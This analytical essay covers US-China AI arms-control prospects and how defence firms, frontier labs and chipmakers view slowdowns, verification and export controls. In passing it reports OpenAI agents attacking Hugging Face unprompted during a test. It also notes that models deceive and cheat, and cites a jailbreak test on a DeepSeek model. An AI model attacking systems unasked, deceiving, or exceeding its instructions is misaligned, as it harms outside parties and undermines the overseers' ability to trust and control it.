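Taken literally, Karp's condition could never be met by a treaty, because countries sign arms control treaties with their adversaries and the treaties do not make them friends. On a more generous reading, he would accept a pause if China really paused too, in which case good verification should satisfy him.

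That reading is hard to reconcile with his other remarks. UnHerd reports that he told Axios "the chance of world survival goes up" as America becomes more dominant in AI. If so, even a perfectly verified limit that bound both countries equally would be a mistake, because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* reports that, when asked what could go wrong with AI, he said the country needed to "absorb a lot of risk", since the technology would go right and wrong either for America or for China. In early September 2026 he was still warning that being left behind might be more dangerous than the technology's harms, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026).

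Karp does support some domestic rules on AI. He has asked for guardrails on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids and defence networks, human oversight of military AI, and regulation tailored to each industry. By July 2026 his emphasis had moved. He said in an interview that Europe had regulated itself out of business, and he urged the administration not to ban open models (Moriarty, 2026, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*).

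Brose thinks it is unsophisticated either to ban autonomous weapons outright or to build whatever an enemy builds. He argues that the laws, policies and testing procedures the United States already has for new weapons can handle autonomous ones too. He would set a "far higher bar" for a machine that hunts for targets than for one that shoots down incoming missiles, where a human would be too slow. He can also imagine giving machines more freedom in a declared war zone. None of these views depends on whether China would comply with a ban, so Brose would presumably oppose a complete ban even if it came with reliable inspections. His distinction between attack and defence could be the basis for a narrower limit, but he did not propose one.

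The interview came out at the end of the month Trump visited Beijing, but neither man mentioned the AI talks in it. Brose's views are still relevant to the military understanding that Bessent described in November. Anduril's automated air defences would have trouble complying with Bessent's broader version, but the narrower version, which covers only major operations, would hardly affect the company.

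Brose also said that a company working for the government must accept the government's decisions about how to use its products, and he criticised Anthropic for trying to impose conditions on the Pentagon. By the same principle, Anduril ought to accept a verified limit if an American president signed one, though it could still lobby against it beforehand.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, objects to restraint on moral grounds. *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discusses his line that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology". In a 2025 TED talk, Luckey gave the example of a land mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from a Russian armoured vehicle. The example counters the view that less intelligent weapons are automatically more humane. But the 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines rather than requiring smarter ones, and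 Luckey's comparison leaves out the option of both sides giving up a weapon. He appears to have said nothing in public about the September calls for a slowdown or the talks with China.

Sankar's manifesto makes eighteen proposals about competition, budgets, staffing and contracts, and none about an agreement with China. Stephens's essay does not discuss arms control either. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he has written elsewhere that investment in defence technology helps to deter "unnecessary wars".

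Gallagher has come closest to rejecting détente itself. In April 2024 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should try to win its competition with China instead of managing it. Gallagher was still in Congress at the time and joined Palantir a few months later. Wanting to win does not rule out an incident channel. Ronald Reagan also wanted to win the Cold War, and in 1984 his administration agreed with Moscow to upgrade the hotline.

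Palantir's leaders supported restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, even though Palantir does not compete with it. This fits the critics' prediction that defence-technology firms would oppose economic opening to China even where they have no sales at risk. But this is weak evidence, because people can worry about a Chinese company holding Americans' data without objecting to the sale of American chips to China.

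### How the deterrent looks from Beijing

The main objection to the firms' case is that China can reason in the same way. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one country arms to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both may end up worse off though neither wanted a fight. Brose used the term in his interview, but only to argue that the United States falls behind if its adversaries build autonomous weapons and it does not. A Chinese official could say the same about Anduril, and could also quote Karp, who told shareholders in 2025 that Palantir was there to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them".

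Even proposals for restraint can look hostile to the other side. Amodei's September essay called for an AI slowdown but also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

The firms would answer that China is arming anyway. If Xi wants Taiwan and is waiting for a good opportunity, American restraint would not relieve any real fear of his. This is a serious reply, and whether it is right depends on Chinese intentions that nobody outside Beijing can see clearly.

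They can also point out that much of what they sell is defensive. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is milder when countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking. Taiwan cannot invade the mainland with jammers and interceptors, so this part of Anduril's business probably does little to threaten China's own security, although Beijing claims the island and objects to anyone arming it. The robotic fighter is harder to call defensive. It flies long distances and fires weapons, and Brose wants to preserve America's ability to "project power" in the region. A foreign observer would also struggle to tell whether a given piece of software protects a base or helps attack one.

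A limit on such weapons would be hard to check, as Sankar's own evidence shows. Large Chinese arms makers got only 27 percent of their revenue from defence in 2023, compared with 73 percent for the American ones. Many of the companies that would make China's drones therefore also make civilian goods. If the rate of production matters more than the stockpile, inspectors who counted finished drones would miss most of the threat. They would have to look inside commercial factories in both countries.

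Karp's remaining answer is that strength makes agreements possible, and the Cold War partly supports this. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a missile-defence system, which the Nixon administration used as a bargaining chip in the talks that led to the 1972 treaty. But the two governments failed to limit missiles that carried several warheads each, a technology the United States led. The US proposal to ban them required on-site inspections, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union then built multiple-warhead missiles of its own, and Henry Kissinger, who had run much of the negotiation, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

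So a lead may persuade a rival to negotiate, but it also gives the leading country a reason not to bargain away its advantage. Neither *Our Oppenheimer Moment* nor *The Defense Reformation* explains how far ahead the United States would have to be before it should negotiate, or what it could then safely give up.

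## The frontier labs' case for keeping the lead and negotiating verified limits

Anthropic, unlike Palantir, has suggested how large America's lead should be. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models. It adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while America is far ahead.

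In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing on the pace of AI while still keeping advanced chips out of China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have also asked for international rules, though not the same ones.

One reason the labs want limits is that they might lose control of their own systems, a risk Palantir and Anduril rarely mention. An agreement with China would therefore be useful to them even if they trusted China completely. But the labs also want to hold China back, which conflicts with seeking its cooperation.

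### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its own successors, which could make it improve faster than people learn to control it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

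Amodei calls his remedy "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models, but capabilities would grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from that year's weak models about controlling strong ones. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

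The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab would give an outside team, such as the non-profit METR, much the same access as its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require it of other labs.

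Some such arrangement would have to come before any verified limit, because an outsider cannot see how fast a lab is training its next model. But evaluators trusted by the US government might not satisfy China. METR is American, and China would presumably want inspectors of its own or from a neutral country. The labs would find it much harder to admit those inspectors, since anyone with an employee's level of access could also learn the lab's secrets.

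In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need government help, partly because competitors who jointly hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, so talks with China could begin before the democracies agree among themselves.

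Amodei's plan also limits how much democracies can slow down to the size of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains. If the lead were six months, the labs could give up about six months before their rivals drew level. Amodei fears that if they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would run the risks American labs were trying to avoid and, if they escaped those risks, could dominate democracies militarily.

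Export controls are meant to increase this allowance. The essay recommends that Washington keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that these measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

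Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable. He restates the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he welcomes the incident hotline that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up. Much of the new material is about American law. Amodei wants a federal bill that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and pace the frontier more generally. He also backs three bills on chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

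### Why Anthropic wants a large lead

Anthropic's May paper gives two reasons why an American lead would make AI safer. First, if America were well ahead, it could more easily persuade Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. Second, in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A larger lead would ease these pressures even if China never signed an agreement.

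The paper has some evidence that Chinese labs take less care. As of last year, only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This supports the case for keeping American labs ahead, but it is also a good reason to talk to the Chinese labs soon, whoever is ahead.

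A lead of 12 to 24 months would be much larger than the present one. Anthropic says the current gap is "at least several months", even though it cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It attributes the small gap to smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If those are the main causes, closing the loopholes might widen the gap considerably. But Anthropic may underrate how much Chinese engineers can do with less computing power, and the 12-to-24-month figure is more a hope about policy than a measurement.

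Anthropic would also gain commercially from its favoured scenario for 2028, the one in which it thinks a safety agreement is most likely. In that scenario, Chinese AI companies cannot compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies", so Anthropic's cheapest competitors would have lost most of their foreign market.

Anthropic has held this view of China since at least early 2025. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its breakthrough models that year, Amodei wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that democracies had to lead in AI and called for governing the supply of chips. Anthropic made both statements well before it planned a stock market listing, but it already had Chinese competitors.

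The call for a slowdown is much newer than the policy of keeping China behind. In a June 2026 policy essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and collecting data on jobs were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". By then he had come to think that the evidence of AI's power and risks was undeniable. The September plan combines a slowdown with keeping China behind, and the two aims are not fully consistent.

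### The proposals to the G7 and the United Nations

The heads of the three labs favoured different international arrangements when the G7 met in June. Altman proposed a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog; Hassabis proposed a standards body; and Amodei preferred a coalition of democracies. A central disagreement was whether to exclude China, as Amodei's coalition would, at least initially.

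Altman's model dates back at OpenAI to at least 2023, when he and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect and audit. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the agency in 1957, so a version without China would lack one of its most useful features, the membership of both rival powers. But the agency mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. Beijing would be unlikely to join an American-led forum that inspected China but exempted the United States.

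A standards body is easier to start than the other two because it can publish tests that companies anywhere may adopt, without governments first settling which countries belong to a treaty. But a common test does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, so a separate agreement would have to specify what happens when a model fails.

Critics objected to Amodei's coalition well before Beijing did. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his June proposal as an alliance that would use supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances, and that an exclusive group would struggle with verification and legitimacy. A smaller group could agree on rules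 sooner, and Amodei wants wider participation later. But by then the members may have already written the rules, and China could only accept or reject them.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their requests to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. Besides the ban on AI-made biological weapons, Amodei asked for ways to verify what models can do and for common standards to test them for misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

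Altman's proposals were closer to a system for reporting incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him reminding the council that competing countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology".

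Neither government took up the larger requests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique in the tech sector", which could serve as a hostile description of Amodei's coalition. The two countries announced an incident channel the next day, but Altman deserves little credit for it because the US Treasury had already proposed one.

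### Whether a lead makes an agreement easier

If the United States builds a lead of 12 to 24 months, slowing down for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research could use up the entire lead. The labs cannot use the same months for both safety research and leverage, because American companies have less to bargain with once they have slowed down enough for China to catch up.

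A slowdown may reduce America's lead by less than this simple sum suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If Chinese labs depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic believes, the effect could be large. That would strengthen Amodei's case for slowing down now, but it would also mean America needs a smaller lead than he seeks.

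To have leverage, the United States also needs something to trade. China would have an obvious reason to accept limits on frontier models if it got advanced chips in return, and Washington could cut off the supply if China cheated. But Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while negotiating, which does not sound like an offer to relax them. Anthropic said in its May paper that a lead would let the United States "incentivize cooperation" but did not explain what the incentive would be. China might settle for a promise that American labs would stop extending their lead, but only if it believed the promise.

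The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and giving up its own bombs once the controls were working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first, the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. The enormous American lead did not produce an agreement, partly because the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection before it could be sure that the United States would disarm.

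In 1979, by contrast, NATO said it would station new missiles in Europe unless Moscow agreed to limit its own. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and four years later the two sides signed a treaty that eliminated the whole category and allowed inspectors into each other's missile sites. This is probably the best precedent for applying pressure and negotiating at the same time. A new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, contributed a lot to the result. But the United States had also offered early on to give up the missiles it was using as pressure, and Amodei has made no comparable offer about chips.

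Outside the labs, people who worry about the same risks disagree about whether America should keep its lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sides with Anthropic. It recommends extending the lead to gain time and leverage, while developing technology that would let governments verify agreements without trusting each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that its draft treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, but judges this better than racing. Giving up the lead would remove the suspicion that the United States wants a treaty to lock in its advantage, but it would also leave America worse placed if China broke the agreement.

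Bauschard adds that a very large lead could frighten Beijing into acting before the lead became permanent, perhaps against Taiwan or the American AI effort. This worry is speculative, but Anthropic can't easily dismiss it, because its own paper says that AI may soon alter the balance of power between nations. Bauschard also questions what counts as a lead, since one country might have the best model while the other puts AI into more factories and weapons.

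### Beijing's reply

The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, which said Amodei's essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific. He called for all parties to work together and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

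Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Strictly speaking, the two aims are compatible, since Washington and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War while also signing several arms control treaties with Moscow.

If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Anthropic could answer that both countries would be safer if neither lost control of its models. That argument would probably persuade China to join an incident channel, since it would give up little by doing so, but it may not persuade China to accept a limit on training while it was behind and still short of chips.

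Later events give this limited support. Less than two weeks after the editorial, Xi agreed to the incident channel, although American chip controls were still in force. Amodei's essay evidently did not deter Beijing from that much cooperation. The agreement does not support a broader conclusion, because Amodei does not speak for the US government, and neither government has offered the other a verified limit on frontier models.

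### Whether the proposals protect rich, closed-model firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, for instance by writing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has argued that proposals like Amodei's favour rich companies with closed models. Delangue has his own interest, since his platform depends on open models. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat".

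Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sympathetic to slowing down. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he wants regulation to change what the market rewards. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and, as Karpf notes, boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

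The objection applies more to arrangements the labs might make among themselves than to evaluators or speed limits that a legislature imposes, which Amodei asked for in November. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous progress, and the labs have most of the expertise. An independent regulator would need its own staff and computing power to disagree with them.

The proposals could favour Anthropic most through their effect on open models. A lab can slow, restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule requiring labs to keep that control after release would suit OpenAI and Anthropic and might end open release at the frontier. Chip controls would also hold back the Chinese companies that supply many of the strongest open models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that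 Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company from this competition.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that regulatory capture explains the labs' support for a slowdown. His doubt is reasonable, because a company seeking protection would normally ask for rules that burden its rivals and leave it free to grow. A limit on frontier development instead restricts the leading companies first and gives smaller competitors time to catch up.

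Still, an agreement to slow down could be profitable for all the labs, since each spends huge sums on its next model partly because the others do. Antitrust law exists because companies often find such agreements attractive. By Trent's account, Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call within hours, which could reflect either a shared fear or a shared commercial interest.

The details of Amodei's bill count against the cynical reading. He opposes a broad ban on state AI laws and says companies that comply with a federal law should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause. A firm seeking regulation that suits it would usually want one national rule and some immunity for following it. So capture explains Anthropic's position on chips and distillation, which clearly serves its interests, better than it explains the company's support for limiting the speed of its own research.

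### What the labs have given up so far

At the Security Council, Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. But ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week after their first calls for pacing. The releases show that the early endorsements required little of anyone, though they were not necessarily hypocritical, since pacing does not mean halting and the models may have been safe.

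Later decisions cost the labs more. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version in November. The delay cost it weeks of sales of a new product, but releasing a model that deceived its users or exceeded its instructions could have cost it more.

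In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is harder to explain as damage control than the pauses after the July hacking. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it planned to wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

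These are real sacrifices for a company that is trying to sell shares and stay ahead of OpenAI, but they are small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and other labs did not have to stop.

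Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. He also objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while trying to set a good example. Amodei would reply that the example has more influence because Anthropic is in the lead. The same reasoning would justify almost any effort to stay there, so it cannot show whether the company would accept losing its lead.

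Embedded evaluators may prove to be the more important concession. Anthropic has begun working with them, and outsiders who can see a training run may notice if the company breaks its commitments. If this works, it could give governments a tested method for checking a limit. But Anthropic volunteered for it and could presumably withdraw. A verified agreement with China would require labs to accept restrictions they could not lift by themselves, which neither the evaluators nor the delays have yet done.

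## The chip and open-model companies' case for trade and against a slowdown

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees with both parts of Amodei's plan. He wants to sell China chips that Amodei would withhold, and he thinks American companies should develop AI as fast as they can. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also opposes a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir signed an open letter against restricting open-weight models.

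### Why Nvidia wants to sell to China

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that companies that build their systems on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, cannot easily switch to another chipmaker. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips therefore stay tied to American technology, and their purchases help pay for Nvidia's research. If they can't buy Nvidia chips, they turn to Huawei, which then earns more, improves its own software and eventually competes with Nvidia in other countries.

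The security objection to selling chips to China is that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else. Washington has licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and Stan put the limit at 75,000 chips each. Elon Musk's xAI opened one of the world's largest AI data centres in 2024 with 100,000 Hopper chips, so one Chinese buyer could get three-quarters of a cluster that was at the frontier two years ago. Anyone who thinks an American lead matters has to count that against the sales.

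Nvidia can correctly reply that it now sells much better chips elsewhere, but Huawei makes so few chips that even Nvidia's older ones would add a lot to China's supply. Huang also told CNN in 2025 that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut them off at any time. This answers only part of the worry, because the military could use a model that a commercial lab had trained on Nvidia chips, and the model would keep working after the supply stopped.

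Another possible defence of sales is that Chinese labs get around the controls anyway. Technopolis News claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer, banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres outside China. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed computers containing them were being smuggled, according to PBS News. If Chinese labs go to such lengths to use Nvidia's best chips, though, they must find domestic chips a poor substitute, which suggests that the controls do hold them back.

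Huang's argument applies only to a fairly narrow range of chips. They have to be good enough that Chinese companies would choose them over Huawei's, but not so good that selling them lets Chinese labs catch up. The H200 may fall in that range, but Beijing had as much say as Washington over whether Chinese companies could buy it.

### What Washington licensed and what Beijing let in

In the year to January 2022, the last before the controls, customers in China and Hong Kong provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Three years later they spent more, about $17 billion, but this was 13 percent of a much larger total. Much of that spending went on weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules. Washington restricted the last of those chips in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell. That October Huang said the company's share of the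 Chinese market had gone from 95 percent to zero.

Trump then agreed to allow H200 sales, and in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, the government began to consider licences case by case. The chips, made in Taiwan, must pass through the United States on the way to China so that Washington can collect a 25 percent tariff.

Deliveries of the H200 chips were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the American limit at up to 100,000 chips per company, higher than the limit Stan (2026) gives, but adds that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Even after the August deliveries, Nvidia forecast no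 data-centre revenue from China, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported. If an H200 costs around $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number Washington had licensed. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Another 600,000 or so remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

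On 17 November Colette Kress, who was standing in as chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not say why. Technopolis News took the halt to mean that the company would rather lose billions than keep testing Washington's patience. But Beijing was already turning away most of the chips, so Nvidia may have had few sales left to lose. Huang was back in charge within a week of the announcement.

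Huang had argued that China would stay dependent on American chips if Washington let it buy them, but when Washington did, Beijing held most of them at the border. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better hardware from Nvidia. Huang could answer that years of American controls led Beijing to this preference. They probably did strengthen its resolve, but in 2015, seven years before the main controls, China had already set targets for making more of its own chips.

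### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for users headquartered in the United States.

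The rule could cost Nvidia far more than the end of the H200 shipments. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Licensed sales to China, at the October quarter's rate, would have brought in less than $10 billion. Critics think as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue can be traced to Chinese demand. This figure is uncertain, partly because many customers are invoiced in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere.

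Kress expected no damage to total revenue, because other customers were waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. If she is right, Nvidia's immediate stake in China is smaller than the Jefferies estimate implies. Nvidia would lose more in the long run if Huawei used a protected home market to become a serious rival. The backlog also strengthens the case against selling to China, because American buyers may have to wait while manufacturers use their capacity to make chips for Chinese buyers.

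The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), emphasizes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Treasury was also leading the AI talks with China, and the announcement came four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The administration evidently saw no need to loosen chip controls to keep talking about safety. Progress on an incident channel may therefore do nothing for Nvidia's sales.

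### The July letter on open models

The letter appeared on 24 July, amid speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models. Officials were worried about security and how popular Chinese models had become. According to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026), the signatories urged the United States to build a "strong, open ecosystem" of its own. They warned that premature restrictions would stifle competition or "drive innovation overseas".

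The companies had different reasons to sign. Nvidia benefits when thousands of organisations run their own models, because they all need chips, whereas a few giant labs can bargain hard or design their own. Meta has released open models for years. Palantir mostly builds software around models that other companies train, so open models lower its costs and make it less dependent on labs that might object to how its customers use their models.

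Their argument about China is a good one against a rule that binds only American developers. Many businesses choose open models because they cost less and can run on the business's own servers, keeping its data in-house. If American companies stopped releasing them, some of these customers would pay for a closed American model, but others would download a Chinese open model. The argument is much weaker against an agreement that China also observed, because its developers would be restricted too.

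Although no lab can recall a released model, openness could also help with such an agreement. Chinese experts can download an American open model and test it thoroughly without visiting the lab that built it, and Americans can do the same with Chinese models. But these tests would not show what either side was still training, which would be the most important thing to check under a limit on development.

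### Huang and Zuckerberg on slowing down

In *'All Together Now' in AI*, a commentary that sides with Huang, Parekh (2026) observed that with Amodei's essay the safety and export-control agendas had become "the same agenda". Nvidia could hardly endorse the whole plan without endorsing a ban on some of its own sales.

Huang's objections went well beyond chips. At a Salesforce conference on 15 September, he said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown, and called the choice between speed and safety a false one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). In an interview a few days later, he dismissed predictions of human extinction as irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects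 AI extinction warnings*).

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents Huang's position as having hardened. In August Huang said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. His policy seems not to have changed much, since both times he left the decision to each company. The estimate of zero is harder to defend, because nobody has the evidence to rule the risk out. Huang also didn't need it to make his case, since someone could reasonably think the risk is very small and still oppose a slowdown.

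Zuckerberg's argument relied more on incentives. He wrote that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so labs already have good reason to make models behave. He also pointed to "significant liability" for any harm they cause, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to wait.

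These incentives work best when the person harmed is a customer who can tell what went wrong. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before there was any customer to complain. Competition also encourages a lab to release a faulty model if it would lose more from a delay than from faults that few users will notice. Liability covers outsiders too, but a company can pay only what it has, and the accidents that worry Amodei could cost far more than that.

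Meta's interests don't obviously explain Zuckerberg's position. Its models trail those of the leading labs, so a limit on frontier development could help it catch up. But outside evaluators and rules about released models would burden it, and Meta may not trust competitors to help write those rules. Zuckerberg shares one of Amodei's concerns. He wants companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, but he would leave this to their judgement.

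A slowdown would not necessarily hurt Nvidia. Amodei told the same conference that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value that existing AI could provide. If so, they would keep buying chips to run today's models even if new ones arrived more slowly. A cap on computing power would directly threaten Nvidia, but Parekh reports that Amodei prefers checkpoints based on what a model can do, because he thinks limits on computing are easier to game. The chip controls in his plan would probably cost Nvidia more than the slowdown.

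### David Sacks's reply to the labs

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he said they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. But he told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", or for a government approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested.

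Investors have reason to share this view because they hope the companies they back will overtake today's leaders, and an approval process could keep those companies out. Sacks's worry about a cartel is also reasonable.

But if the two labs agree to slow down, as he suggested, they risk breaking the law that he refused to waive. His remark about liability also fits poorly with Amodei's later proposals, because they would leave companies open to lawsuits.

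### Why hawk and dove are poor labels

Huang sounds dovish on chip sales to China and hawkish on limits to AI, while Amodei sounds the reverse. Despite its warnings about China, Palantir signed the same letter as a company that wants to sell chips there. The signatories cited Chinese competition as a reason for looser rules on models, though Anthropic cites it as a reason for tighter chip controls.

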